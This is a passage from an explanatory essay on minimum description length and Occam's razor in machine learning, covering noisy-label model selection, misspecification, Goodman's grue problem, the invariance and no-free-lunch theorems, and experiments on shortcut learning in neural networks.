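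The estimate is only an upper limit, and it depends on the learner. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) notes that it is close only if the finished model compresses the data well and showing examples to the learner is an efficient way to convey the model. A slow learner makes a simple rule look complicated. The total message also grows with the sample whenever some noise remains. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) therefore proposes counting only the area under the loss curve that lies above a fixed level of acceptable loss, which measures the difficulty of the task rather than of one sample.

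The prequential code has a poorer record of choosing between models than related codes. *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* examines the version that always predicts with the member of a class that has fit the data best so far. In experiments, its error rate in choosing a model fell more slowly than that of Bayesian codes or NML, even in some cases where its messages were shorter.

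### Few examples and noisy labels

With enough clean labels, the right rule saves more bits on exceptions than its length adds. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, tested how many examples this takes when labels are noisy. They divided the line from 0 to 1 into 100 equal intervals, labelled alternately "yes" and "no". They drew random points and flipped each label with a probability of 20 per cent. For every possible number of boundaries, a program found the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample, and they used MDL to choose among these rules.

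Their code lists the sample points where the rule changes its answer (the boundaries), then the points the rule gets wrong. H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the average number of bits needed to record a yes-or-no item that is "yes" with probability p. With m examples, d boundaries and a fraction e of mistakes, the description takes about m × H(d/m) bits for the rule and m × H(e) bits for the mistakes.

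A rule can avoid all mistakes by putting a boundary wherever two neighbouring points have different labels. Most of these boundaries are there only to fit flipped labels. Kearns and colleagues give a formula for the expected number of boundaries, which comes to 676 for 2,000 examples. Their formulas imply roughly these lengths in bits.

| Description | 500 examples | 2,000 examples | 4,000 examples |
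|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, every label listed | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| The 100 true intervals, plus the flipped labels | 722 | 2,017 | 3,562 |
| A boundary at every change of label | 483 | 1,846 | 3,656 |

At 500 examples, the true rule gives the longest of the three descriptions, longer even than using no rule. The experiment followed the same pattern. MDL selected about 200 boundaries at 500 examples and about 650 at 2,000, but the number fell to 100 by 4,000.

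With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, 15,000 examples were not enough. Knowing the true intervals then saves less than 0.03 bits per label, or about 436 bits in total, while encoding the boundaries takes about 870 bits.

A patched rule can still be useful. With 20 per cent noise and fewer than about 1,000 examples, MDL made fewer errors than the two other methods in the comparison, one of which used too few intervals. Between about 1,000 and 2,500 examples, however, MDL kept adding boundaries but its error stopped falling. Raising the penalty for boundaries did not solve the problem, because MDL then used too few in small samples.

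The remaining method was cross-validation, which set aside a tenth of the examples and chose the rule with the fewest mistakes on them. It was close to the best method at every sample size, though never the best. Kearns and colleagues also proved that any method using only a rule's training error and its complexity relative to the sample size has a large error on at least one of two problems. Cross-validation does well on both, so fresh examples provide information that a rule's length and fit together do not.

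Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, summarize a reply by Murlikrishna Viswanathan, Wallace and other supporters of MML, who blamed the code used by Kearns and colleagues. They argued that this code did not account for precision, since it placed every boundary exactly between two sample points. When labels are noisy, the data do not determine a true boundary that exactly, so it can be stated more coarsely, but a patch around a single flipped label needs the exact position. MDL apparently did well on the same problem with a code that accounted for precision.

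The principle survives with this reply, but the crude two-part code is still incomplete because it does not specify how to encode the rules. For the same data, the shortest description used a rule with hundreds of patches under one reasonable code and a rule without patches under another.

### Short descriptions that nobody can find

The ideal form of MDL would use the shortest program for the data, which no procedure can compute in general. Practical versions compare only the rules that a search has found. The interval problem is a rare case in which a fast search finds the best rule of every size. Even choosing which of just 50 possible measurements to use means comparing 2⁵⁰ sets, about a million billion. Grünwald and Roos note that statisticians usually prefer the Lasso, a faster method that penalizes the size of each measurement's weight instead of the number of measurements used.

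Failure to find a short rule is therefore weak evidence that none exists. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a small secret key into a long string of bits. Cryptographers believe that some generators produce strings that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. If a teacher took labels from such a string, the intended concept would have a very short description, but practical learners could not distinguish the labels from noise. Finzi and colleagues propose measuring information relative to an observer with limited computing time. They roughly estimate how much such an observer can learn, again using the area under the loss curve and above the final loss.

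### When every available rule is wrong

More data eventually corrected MDL in the interval problem, at least at moderate noise. Grünwald and Langford built a problem in which more data never help. It has one good classifier and an endless list of bad ones, and each classifier predicts from its own column of the data. Suppose the good classifier is wrong on 20 per cent of cases and each bad one on 30 per cent.

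The bad classifiers are all right on the easy cases, which make up 40 per cent of the total, but on the hard 60 per cent each one answers as if by tossing its own coin. A sample of 1,000 has about 600 hard cases, and a given bad classifier gets them all right with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. But the list of bad classifiers is endless, so one of the first 2⁶⁰⁰ or so will probably fit the whole sample by luck.

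Naming the lucky classifier takes about 600 bits, if the code gives the classifier in position k a codeword of about log₂ k bits, as common codes for whole numbers do. The good classifier takes only a few bits to name, but encoding its mistakes takes another 1,000 × H(0.2), or 722 bits, so MDL selects the lucky one. With 10,000 examples the totals are about 6,000 and 7,220 bits, and the choice is equally bad. In the worst case that Grünwald and Langford prove, the best classifier has an error of 20 per cent and MDL selects one with an error of almost 36 per cent.

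The Occam bound still holds here, because for a 600-bit rule and 1,000 examples it allows an error of about 42 per cent. In the form that allows mistakes, the bound is the rule's training error plus a term that depends on its length. For 1,000 examples this gives about 0.46 for the lucky classifier and 0.26 for the good one, so a learner that minimizes the bound chooses the good one. MDL also uses description length, but trades it against mistakes at the wrong rate.

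The rate is wrong because the code relies on a false assumption. It turns each classifier into probabilities as if the classifier were equally likely to err on every case and no other information would help predict the label. In this problem the other columns do help, since on the easy cases all the bad classifiers agree and are right. Statisticians call a model with a false assumption like this misspecified. Grünwald and Langford also describe a variant in which the good classifier is the best possible and errs only on hard cases, with the same result.

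If the good classifier's probabilities had been the true ones, a rival code chosen in advance would have had a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ of giving a description at least k bits shorter. A win by 122 bits would then have been practically impossible. This bound no longer holds when the best available hypothesis is only an approximation, as it usually is outside artificial tasks.

The construction is contrived, and Grünwald and Langford concede that their way of turning yes-or-no classifiers into probabilities is not the usual one for decision trees. Trees normally get a separate error rate for each leaf, which avoids the false assumption but makes the set of hypotheses much larger. The failure also requires a very rich class of classifiers, one with infinite VC dimension. But *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), by Grünwald and van Ommen, reports similar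 behaviour in ordinary linear regression. The standard model assumes the same amount of noise everywhere, but the noise in their data varied. As the sample grew, Bayesian inference moved to models with more and more terms. Grünwald and Roos report that the problem also occurs with some real data sets.

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to raise the probability of the data to a power η, usually below 1. The learner then minimizes L(H) + η × L(D|H), which gives exceptions less weight relative to clauses. In the example with 1,000 cases, an η of one half reduces the good classifier's 722 bits to 361, while the lucky one stays at 600, so the learner chooses the good classifier. A clause now has to remove twice as many exceptions to reduce the total.

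Standard MDL and Bayesian methods cannot learn the learning rate η from the data. The "Safe Bayesian" method can, and it tends to choose a small value when the standard method fails to concentrate on a few hypotheses. Its developers call the results "quite encouraging". They designed it for Bayesian codes, but Grünwald and Roos cite later work suggesting that the same change should work for MDL in general.

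The choice of code for the rules also matters more when the model is misspecified, meaning that the class doesn't contain the truth. Grünwald and Langford conclude that the choice can then remain crucial "even with an infinite amount of data". If the class does contain the truth, MDL finds it with enough data under almost any code.

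## The case that simplicity depends on the language of description

The divisibility rule takes 30 bits in the 32-symbol language partly because that language has a symbol for "mod". In a language without that symbol, the rule would be longer, and a rival rule might be shorter than it. Critics of Occam's razor conclude that length measures how well a rule suits a vocabulary. In their view, a preference for short rules is one bias among many and needs to be justified like any other.

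### Green and grue

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose every emerald examined before some future time t was green. The natural conclusion is that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented a rival word, "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* article defines a thing as grue if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two conclusions disagree about every emerald first examined after t, because a grue one would be blue.

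"Green" seems simpler than "grue" because "grue" needs a clause about the date. In a language with 32 symbols, including "green", "blue", "early" (examined before t) and "if", each symbol takes 5 bits. Counting the end mark, "green" takes two symbols, or 10 bits. "Grue" has to be written as "if early, green, otherwise blue", which takes five symbols ("if", "early", "green", "blue" and the end mark), or 25 bits.

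For people who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", the second of which covers things examined before t that are blue and all other things that are green, "grue" would take 10 bits. To express our "green", they would have to write "if examined before t, grue, otherwise bleen".

| Rule for emeralds | Bits in the green/blue language | Bits in the grue/bleen language |
|---|---|---|
| All are green | 10 | 25 |
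| All are grue | 25 | 10 |

If each extra bit halves a rule's probability, a gap of 15 bits gives odds of about 33,000 to 1, in favour of green for speakers of the first language and in favour of grue for speakers of the second. Examining more emeralds before t cannot bring the two groups closer, since each new green emerald fits both rules.

Rudolf Carnap suggested in 1947 that induction should use only words whose definitions mention no particular time or place. This restriction fails because a grue speaker's definition of "green" mentions t. The two languages have the same structure, so the wording of the rules doesn't show which language to use.

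Richard Swinburne instead pointed out that someone can tell that a stone is green without knowing the date, but needs the date to tell whether it is grue. This breaks the symmetry for some learners. A program that receives only a camera image, with no clock, cannot compute "grue" in any language. But many data sets include the date, and the problem remains for a learner that has it.

### When a clause is a patch

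The same trick works on the careless teacher's labels. The patched rule was "n is not 350 and 7 divides n, or n is 45, or n is 612". If a language has a single symbol, "zev", for the numbers that satisfy this rule, the patched rule becomes very short. Divisibility by 7 becomes "n is zev and is not 45 or 612, or n is 350", so the intended concept now looks like the patched one. Counting disagreements does not show which rule is patched, because the two rules disagree on the same three numbers whichever one we start from.

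However, nobody is likely to have a word like "zev" before seeing the labels. There are about 166 million ways to choose which three of 1,000 numbers are mislabeled, and each gives a different patched rule. A prefix code can describe at most 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, rules in 17 bits or fewer, so in any language fewer than one in a thousand of these patched rules can be that short. If the mistakes are accidental and the language was fixed beforehand, it almost certainly has no short name for them.

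Grue differs from a patch, which is added to get particular training cases right. Its date clause changes no answer about any emerald examined so far and affects only unseen cases. The counting argument doesn't help here, because one unusual word is enough to make a language favour one unusual rule. Length is therefore better evidence against clauses that fit accidents in the data than against clauses that take effect only outside it.

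### The invariance theorem

Defenders of description length often answer with the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each published in the 1960s. It applies to universal languages, meaning those that can express any program a computer could run. For two such languages, let K₁(x) and K₂(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs that produce x. The theorem states that there is a constant c such that, for every x,

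|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for the second language, written in the first. Putting this interpreter in front of any program in the second language gives an equivalent program in the first. The new program is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. The same argument works in the other direction, so c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

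The constant matters little for a description of a million bits but a great deal for short rules. An interpreter of only 60 symbols in the 32-symbol language takes 300 bits, and interpreters for everyday programming languages are far longer. Suppose that c is 300 and that two rival rules take 30 and 60 bits in the first language. In the second language, the theorem allows the 30-bit rule to take up to 330 bits and the 60-bit rule to take as few as 10. It guarantees that two rules keep their order only if their lengths differ by more than 2c, which here is 600 bits, and these two differ by only 30.

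Muhlstein (2020) generalizes this in *The Relativity of Induction*. For any finite set of rules that fit the data, one can construct a universal language that puts their lengths in any chosen order. Nor can one pick out the simplest language, because each language is the simplest when measured in itself, as the only one that needs no interpreter.

The theorem still limits how far the choice of language can favour a memorised list over the rule. Suppose the teacher tosses a coin for each number up to some limit to decide whether to show it. The learner memorises the multiples of 7 it has seen and answers "no" to everything else. Because the coin determines which multiples are on the list, the list almost always takes about one bit per multiple in any language fixed beforehand. It therefore takes about 142 bits for numbers up to 1,000 and 1,428 bits for numbers up to 10,000. The divisibility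 rule never takes more than 330 bits in the second language. In that language, the list may be shorter than the rule for numbers up to 1,000, but almost certainly not for numbers up to 10,000.

A change of language can therefore increase the amount of data needed before a general rule becomes shorter than a memorised list, but with enough data the rule will always be shorter. More data cannot change which of the green and grue rules is shorter, because neither gets longer as the data grow.

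### Averaging over every labelling

The no-free-lunch theorems can be used to argue against preferring simple rules, whatever the language of description. They show that, averaged over all possible ways of labelling the cases, no learner does better than any other on cases it has not seen.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tried six kinds and found none tasty. The two untried kinds are both hot and bright, one smelly and the other not. They can be labelled in four ways. One labelling follows from the short rule "never tasty", and another from the longer rule "tasty only if hot, bright and smelly".

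| True labels (without smell, with smell) | Error of "never tasty" | Error of "tasty only if hot, bright and smelly" |
|---|---|---|
| not tasty, not tasty | 0 | ½ |
| not tasty, tasty | ½ | 0 |
| tasty, not tasty | ½ | 1 |
| tasty, tasty | 1 | ½ |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

Any other prediction also has an average error of one half. If all labellings are equally likely, each label is like a separate coin toss, and the six known labels give no information about the other two.

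Schaffer (1994) argued in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* that whatever a learner gains over guessing in some situations, it must lose in others. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) compared cross-validation with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method that makes the most errors on the examples set aside. Averaged over all labellings, the two do equally well. *The Law of Conservation of Generalization Performance* concludes that Occam's razor can be a valuable bias only for some subset of all possible tasks.

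This does not contradict the Occam bound, which covers only short rules that fit, because random labels almost never have one.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested how the value of a simplicity bias depends on the task. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible combinations of seven yes-or-no attributes and tested them on the rest. They weakened the simplicity bias in some networks by starting training from more widely scattered weights. When the intended concept was simple, the network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors. This advantage shrank as the concepts became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex ones. A learner that chose at random among all the rules that fit the training data did no better than chance. All three learners would perform equally well on average across every possible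 concept, because the vast majority of concepts are complex.

### Real tasks are not random labellings

The obvious reply to Schaffer's law is that real problems are not spread evenly over all possible labellings. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?* (1995) accepts the law but argues that its way of adding up performance is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Treating all labellings as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so all learners come out equal.

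Wolpert answered that people who believe the world favours their algorithm should have to prove it, and that they cannot do so without relying on past experience. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the uniform average is also an assumption, which Wolpert does not justify. They also question whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to whole learning situations, as if each were a random draw.

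In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues trained networks on real data sets and used the networks' predictions to encode the labels. For most of the tables and for two standard image collections, the total length of the encoded labels and the network's description was well below that of a plain list of labels. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much, since the chance of saving k bits is at most 2¹⁻ᵏ.

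In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues arranged the columns of ordinary tables, such as records of airline delays, as the pixels of an image. They gave these images to convolutional networks, which were designed for photographs. The networks predicted well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. A bound based on the compressed size of each network accounted for most of its accuracy. They conclude that real tasks from very different fields share a kind of simplicity that networks are also biased towards.

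The compression result does not depend much on the choice of language. If a data set's labels can be compressed by thousands of bits, the constant of a few hundred bits for changing languages cannot cancel the saving. The result of the experiment with GPT-3, an early large language model, does depend on the language. The researchers generated number sequences from small arithmetic expressions and found that the model gave exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer expressions. The expressions used only addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position in the sequence, i. For example, the first four terms of (2 + i) × i are 0, 3, 8 and 15. The prime numbers have no short expression in this language, although they have a short name in English. The experiment therefore shows a preference for sequences that are simple in one vocabulary, close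 to that of school arithmetic.

The compressibility of data is a good answer to the no-free-lunch theorems, but not to Goodman's grue problem. A world where all emeralds are green and a world where all are grue are both highly regular, and describing either in the other's language takes only a few extra bits. A learner who knows that the world is simple cannot tell from that alone which of two simple rules it follows.

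### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker form of the no-free-lunch result, in which any learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. But they argue that most standard methods also take a model as input, which is the set of rules or probabilities that the user is willing to consider. Such a method should be judged by whether it makes good use of the model it receives.

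Empirical risk minimization, for instance, takes a set of rules and picks the one with the fewest errors on the examples. If there are N rules and n examples drawn independently from one source, the chosen rule's expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most √(ln N / 2n). For a billion rules, that is about 10 percentage points after 1,000 examples and about 3 after 10,000. A method that picks the rule with the most errors approaches the error of the worst rule at the same rate. This is a good reason to prefer the first method for any given set of rules, and it assumes only that the examples are drawn independently from one source.

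MDL needs a code for the rules as well as the data, because a rule's length depends on the code used to describe it. A user with good reason to trust the code has good reason to trust the result, but the theorems do not supply the reason to trust the code, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept. The user's reasons for a model usually come from earlier learning, which had its own assumptions. Tracing these back leads to the philosophical problem of what justifies generalising from experience.

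In some fields the choice of language seems easy. In Sterkenburg's example of curve fitting, almost everyone ranks straight lines as simpler than quadratic curves. The set of straight lines is also smaller, so the familiar ranking agrees with the theory. But the two can disagree, as they do for the curves sin(αx). These look very simple if we count adjustable numbers, because α is the only one. Yet adjusting α can produce any pattern of labels on suitably chosen points, and fitting m arbitrary labels requires specifying α to at least about m bits of precision. Sterkenburg thinks natural rankings of simplicity may explain why simple rules often do well, but says that they do not justify preferring simple rules.

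### A language shared by teacher and learner

Another reply applies especially to intended concepts. An intended concept is whatever the teacher had in mind, whereas whether emeralds stay green is a fact about emeralds. The teacher thought of the concept in some vocabulary, and people tend to have short expressions for the distinctions they often make. If the learner counts length in the teacher's language, a short rule might be a good guess at what the teacher meant, even if short rules are no more likely than long ones to describe nature correctly.

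A code length of k bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. If the teacher picks each k-bit rule with that probability, weighting rules by length is exactly the right way to guess the teacher's choice. Benchmarks with planted rules come close to this condition because their makers write the rules in the same symbols that the learner has to use.

Goodman's own solution to the grue problem was similar. He said that people rightly prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning they have used it in many more past predictions than "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as an account of how people choose their words for induction, not as a proof that the choice will succeed. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that entrenchment does not solve the problem. Past usage may be weak evidence about emeralds, but it is much stronger evidence about what a teacher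 means, since someone who has said "green" all their life is unlikely to be thinking of grue.

Suppose that, for every rule under consideration, the lengths in the teacher's and the learner's languages differ by at most d bits. If two rules then differ by more than 2d bits in the learner's language, the teacher's language must rank them in the same order. This is the condition from the invariance theorem, applied to only a few candidate rules instead of all programs. A gap of 30 bits can be trusted only if the two languages agree to within 15 bits on each rule, which is three symbols of the 32-symbol language.

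Two people working on the same algebra problem might meet that standard, but a person and an image classifier probably would not. The teacher can say "cat" in one word, but recognising a cat from pixels takes a long computation, while checking whether the top-left pixel is red takes almost none. Adding "cat" to the learner's vocabulary as a bare label would not help, because the learner would still need a procedure for applying it. Sharing a language in this sense means sharing the concepts behind the words, and those concepts may be what the teacher was trying to teach.

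The intended concept may not be the shortest rule that fits, even in a perfectly shared language. "Yes if the number is greater than 9" is 10 bits shorter than divisibility by 7 in the same 32-symbol language. If the teacher shows only examples that fit both rules, length favours the wrong one by about 1,000 to 1. A better vocabulary might reverse this, but so would one more example, such as 10 labelled "no".

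According to the reply, therefore, length is useful only if the learner already has roughly the teacher's concepts, which cannot be determined from length itself. Muhlstein argues that learners inherit such starting points from earlier learning, including researchers' choices, human culture and biological evolution. If so, the success of a short rule is partly due to the people or processes that supplied the vocabulary.

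A partial check is to measure the same rules in several languages that the teacher would find reasonable. Suppose one language has a single symbol for "is a multiple of 7", and another has no "mod", so the rule must be written as "some m exists with 7 × m = n". With end marks, the intended rule takes 15 bits in the first and 40 in the second, against 30 in the original language. "Greater than 9" takes 20 bits in all three, so it is longer than the intended rule in one language and shorter in the other two. The careless teacher's three patches add at least 60 bits in every language if written out in symbols. Length therefore counts against the patched rule in all three languages, but whether it counts against "greater than 9" depends on which symbols the language has.

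## The case that the shortest rule is often a shortcut

Suppose a teacher wants a learner to learn "divisible by 7", but the examples also fit "greater than 9". A learner that always takes the shortest fitting rule will choose "greater than 9". A preference for brevity can therefore cause a learner to miss the intended concept.

Machine-learning researchers observed shortcuts in practice before they described them in terms of description length. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) credits Robert Geirhos and colleagues with coining the term "shortcut learning" in 2020. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, a language model, judged whether one sentence follows from another by surface cues such as shared words. Such a rule would accept "the cat chased the dog" as a consequence of "the dog chased the cat". In 2020, Shah and colleagues traced such failures to simplicity bias.

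### Shortcuts defined by length

Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended one on every training input and has a shorter description. If a shortcut exists, a learner that returns the shortest fitting rule cannot return the intended rule.

In the first example, the intended rule, written 0ⁿ1ⁿ, accepts any string of one or more 0s followed by the same number of 1s. The learner sees every string of 0s and 1s up to four symbols long, with its correct label. Only 01 and 0011 are labelled "yes", so a rule that accepts just those two strings fits the data perfectly. But it rejects 000111 and every longer string that the intended rule accepts.

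Suppose the general rule takes 60 bits, and a list of the training strings takes two bits for each symbol and each end mark. The two-item list then takes 16 bits. If the training strings run to eight symbols, the list has four items and takes 48 bits, which is still shorter than the rule. If they run to ten symbols, the list has five items and takes 70 bits, so the general rule is shorter.

In the second example, the learner sees networks of points joined by lines, with two of the points marked. In every "yes" case, the points form a single ring and the marked points lie exactly opposite each other. In every "no" case, there are two separate rings with one marked point on each. The intended rule checks that the marked points share a ring and are half its length apart. "Some path joins the marked points" gives the same answers on these examples and is usually simpler, but it wrongly answers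 "yes" when the marked points are neighbours on a ring.

Unlike the two-item list, the path rule is general and has no special cases. Nothing in its text would make a reader suspect it, and it would be the intended concept if the teacher wanted to know whether two points are connected. A search for patches would therefore find the fault in the first example but not in the second.

### Reading more than the question needs

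Yang and colleagues apply the idea to language models that write out their intermediate steps. In chain of thought, the usual method, a model writes every step into one growing text and can read all of it when choosing the next word. In the recursive method, the model opens a fresh context for each subproblem, solves it there and passes back only the answer.

To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result, a recursive model computes double(2) = 4 in one context and square(4) = 6 in another. When it does the final addition, its context contains the original question and the 6 but not the working that produced the 6, whereas a chain-of-thought model's context contains the question and all the working.

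Letting a network read the full text does little harm on cases like those in training. Yang and colleagues prove that such a network can imitate any network that reads isolated contexts, with only a constant factor more parameters. The full-text learner's Occam bound is therefore at most a constant factor larger, apart from a small fixed term.

The relevant context is the part of the text that determines the right answer. Their main theorem concerns cases where a rule reads the whole text, fits all the training examples, and is shorter than any fitting rule that reads only the relevant context. The theorem states that such a rule must depend on irrelevant text. For at least one training example, it gives the right answer in the original setting but a wrong answer when the same subproblem appears on its own.

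The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the short rule gave the same answer to each training subproblem with and without its surroundings. Then it would still fit every training example when given only the relevant context. But the short rule is by assumption shorter than every rule that does this, so the supposition must be false.

A difference in length is thus enough to show that the rule depends on irrelevant text, but a rule can depend on irrelevant text without being shorter. Yang and colleagues also point out that the difference cannot arise if the training set contains every subproblem on its own, since any rule that fits the training set must then answer those subproblems correctly. Even then, a learner may choose a rule that fails when different text surrounds a subproblem.

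### Arithmetic with and without the surrounding text

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, each with roughly 10 million parameters, to evaluate expressions like the one above. One was given full traces, which record every step of the working, and the other was given isolated contexts. With enough training examples, both were nearly perfect on new expressions from the same source.

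They then trained both networks only on traces of up to 595 tokens (words, digits and symbols) and tested them on longer ones.

| Length of trace, relative to the training limit | Isolated contexts, correct answers | Full trace, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
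| 2.5 to 3 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

A network guessing digits would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The isolated-context network stayed above 90 per cent in every group except the longest, where some individual contexts were longer than any in training. Without those cases, its accuracy in that group was 85.0 per cent.

These results alone do not show that the full-trace network had learned a shortcut. Both networks learn a separate code for each position in the text, and the full-trace network had no training at positions far beyond the 595th, which could explain much of the fall. Yang and colleagues accept that the errors do not identify the rule behind them, so they ran a second set of experiments with shortcuts they had planted.

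In one of these, a long sub-calculation within the expression gives z. The network has to square z twice and add a second number, again keeping only the last digit. In training, the researchers chose the second number so that the final answer always equalled z. If z is 3, squaring it twice gives 81, which leaves 1, and the second number is 2, so the answer is 3. A network that reads the full trace can skip the last steps and copy the 3 from the earlier working. In the test, the second number is random. If z is still 3 but the second number is 5, the right answer is 6, and copying gives 3.

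Both networks scored 100 per cent on cases like those in training. In the test, the isolated-context network got 87.3 per cent right and the full-trace network got 7.0 per cent. The full-trace network gave the copied value in 92.7 per cent of its answers. This result is much better evidence of a shortcut than the length experiment, because the wrong answers are the ones the shortcut would produce and the test expressions have the same form as the training ones.

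In another construction, the answer was yes or no, and in training it always matched whether its position in the trace was odd or even. The researchers reversed that relation for the test. The full-trace network got 9.7 per cent right, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it was relying on position. Across all six constructions, the full-trace network gave the shortcut's answer in 69.7 to 99.3 per cent of test cases, while the isolated-context network's accuracy ranged from 86.0 to 99.7 per cent.

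The isolated contexts worked because the researchers knew which text was irrelevant and hid it. They left out an earlier version of the copying test because its final context revealed z, so the isolated-context network could learn the same shortcut. They also did not measure the length of the copying rule or the intended rule. The experiments therefore show that networks learn shortcuts when the input makes them available, but not that they learn them because they are shorter.

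### How many examples until the shortcut loses

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, by Tom Marty and colleagues, comes closer to testing the role of length, because it estimates the lengths and uses them to predict which rule a network will learn. It treats a network as a learner that minimizes

bits for the model + N × excess bits per example,

where N is the number of examples. The excess is the average number of bits a rule needs to encode a label, beyond what the true probabilities would need. Model bits do not depend on N, while the excess grows in proportion to it. A short, slightly inaccurate rule therefore wins when N is small and loses when N is large.

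Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits and has an excess of 0.2 bits per example, roughly the excess of a rule that is wrong on 3 per cent of training cases. Suppose also that the intended rule takes 1,100 bits and has no excess.

| Examples | Shortcut, total bits | Intended rule, total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 1,100 |
| 5,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 20,000 | 4,100 | 1,100 |

The learner switches at N = 5,000, the difference in model bits (1,000) divided by the difference in excess (0.2). Shortening the intended rule makes the switch happen earlier. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining (earlier training on other data) has this effect. If it reduced the intended rule to 600 bits, the learner would switch at 2,500 examples.

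The experiment testing the theory used images of handwritten digits, and the task was to say whether each digit is 5 or more. Each image belongs to one of two groups, which the paper calls environments. In the first, low digits are green and high digits are red, and in the second the colours are reversed. Colour is a simple cue, but it is useful only to a learner that knows which group an image belongs to or sees one group much more often than the other.

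In the first scenario, three quarters of the images came from one group, so colour alone gave the right label 75 per cent of the time. The digit's shape always gave the right label but was harder to learn. A colour-only rule has an excess of about 0.81 bits per example. As the theory predicted, networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on many.

In the second scenario the two groups were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15 per cent of the labels before colouring the digits, which limited any rule based on shape alone to 85 per cent accuracy. They then added a watermark to the edge of each image, drawn from 50 random patterns for one group and a different 50 for the other. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the group and then read the label from the colour, even when the label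 had been flipped.

Here the intended rule, which relies on shape, is the shorter of the two. Networks used it at moderate sample sizes, but with more data they switched to the watermarks and colours, once the extra accuracy outweighed the bits needed to memorise the patterns. The memorised rule would be useless on a new group of images with new watermarks. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes protect the intended rule.

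A single task may have both problems. In the worked example, suppose that labelling errors give the intended rule an excess of 0.1 bits per example and the shortcut 0.3, and that a third rule has no excess because it uses cues specific to the training groups. The intended rule still overtakes the shortcut at 5,000 examples. If the third rule takes 2,100 bits, it overtakes the intended rule at 10,000 examples, so the intended rule gives the shortest total description between those two sizes. If the third rule takes only 1,400 bits, the learner switches from the shortcut to the third rule at about 4,300 examples and never chooses the intended one.

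Marty and colleagues repeated the experiments with different amounts of noise and numbers of watermarks. For each version, they calculated the sample size at which the switch should happen and found the size at which it did. The correlation between the calculated and observed sizes was 0.976.

That is strong support for the theory on this task, although the networks and images were small and the researchers supplied the candidate rules. The networks also moved gradually from one cue to another, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. The researchers measured rule length with a prequential code, so a rule counts as short if the same kind of network learns it from few examples. The result therefore shows that how quickly a network learns each cue separately predicts which cue it will use when several are present, but not that the number of symbols in a written rule would predict the same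 thing.

### When more varied data helps

These failures may be due more to the examples than to the preference for short rules. If the teacher draws numbers at random from 1 to 1,000, "greater than 9" is wrong about 85 per cent of the time. Each exception takes about 10 bits to list, so with just two exceptions the shortcut takes 40 bits in total, compared with 30 for divisibility by 7.

Chen, Ma and Li (2025) make this defence precise in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*. They study a learner that sees every string up to some length with its correct label and returns the simplest rule that fits. Only finitely many rules are at least as simple as the intended one, and each wrong one disagrees with it on some string. Once the training strings are long enough to include one such string for each wrong rule, the learner returns a rule that is right on strings of any length.

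For some kinds of rule, they calculate how long the strings have to be. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. If the intended rule needs c states, strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough. For example, an automaton can test whether a binary number is divisible by 7 with seven states, one for each remainder, so the 8,191 strings of up to 12 binary digits would be enough.

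No finite automaton can recognise 0ⁿ1ⁿ, because it would have to count without limit. That rule belongs to a larger class, the context-free grammars. Chen and colleagues prove that for this class, no procedure can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the intended rule. With such a procedure, a program could decide whether any two grammars accept the same strings by comparing them up to that length, but no program can decide this in general. The learner will still find the right rule eventually, but there is no general way to know in advance when it will have done so.

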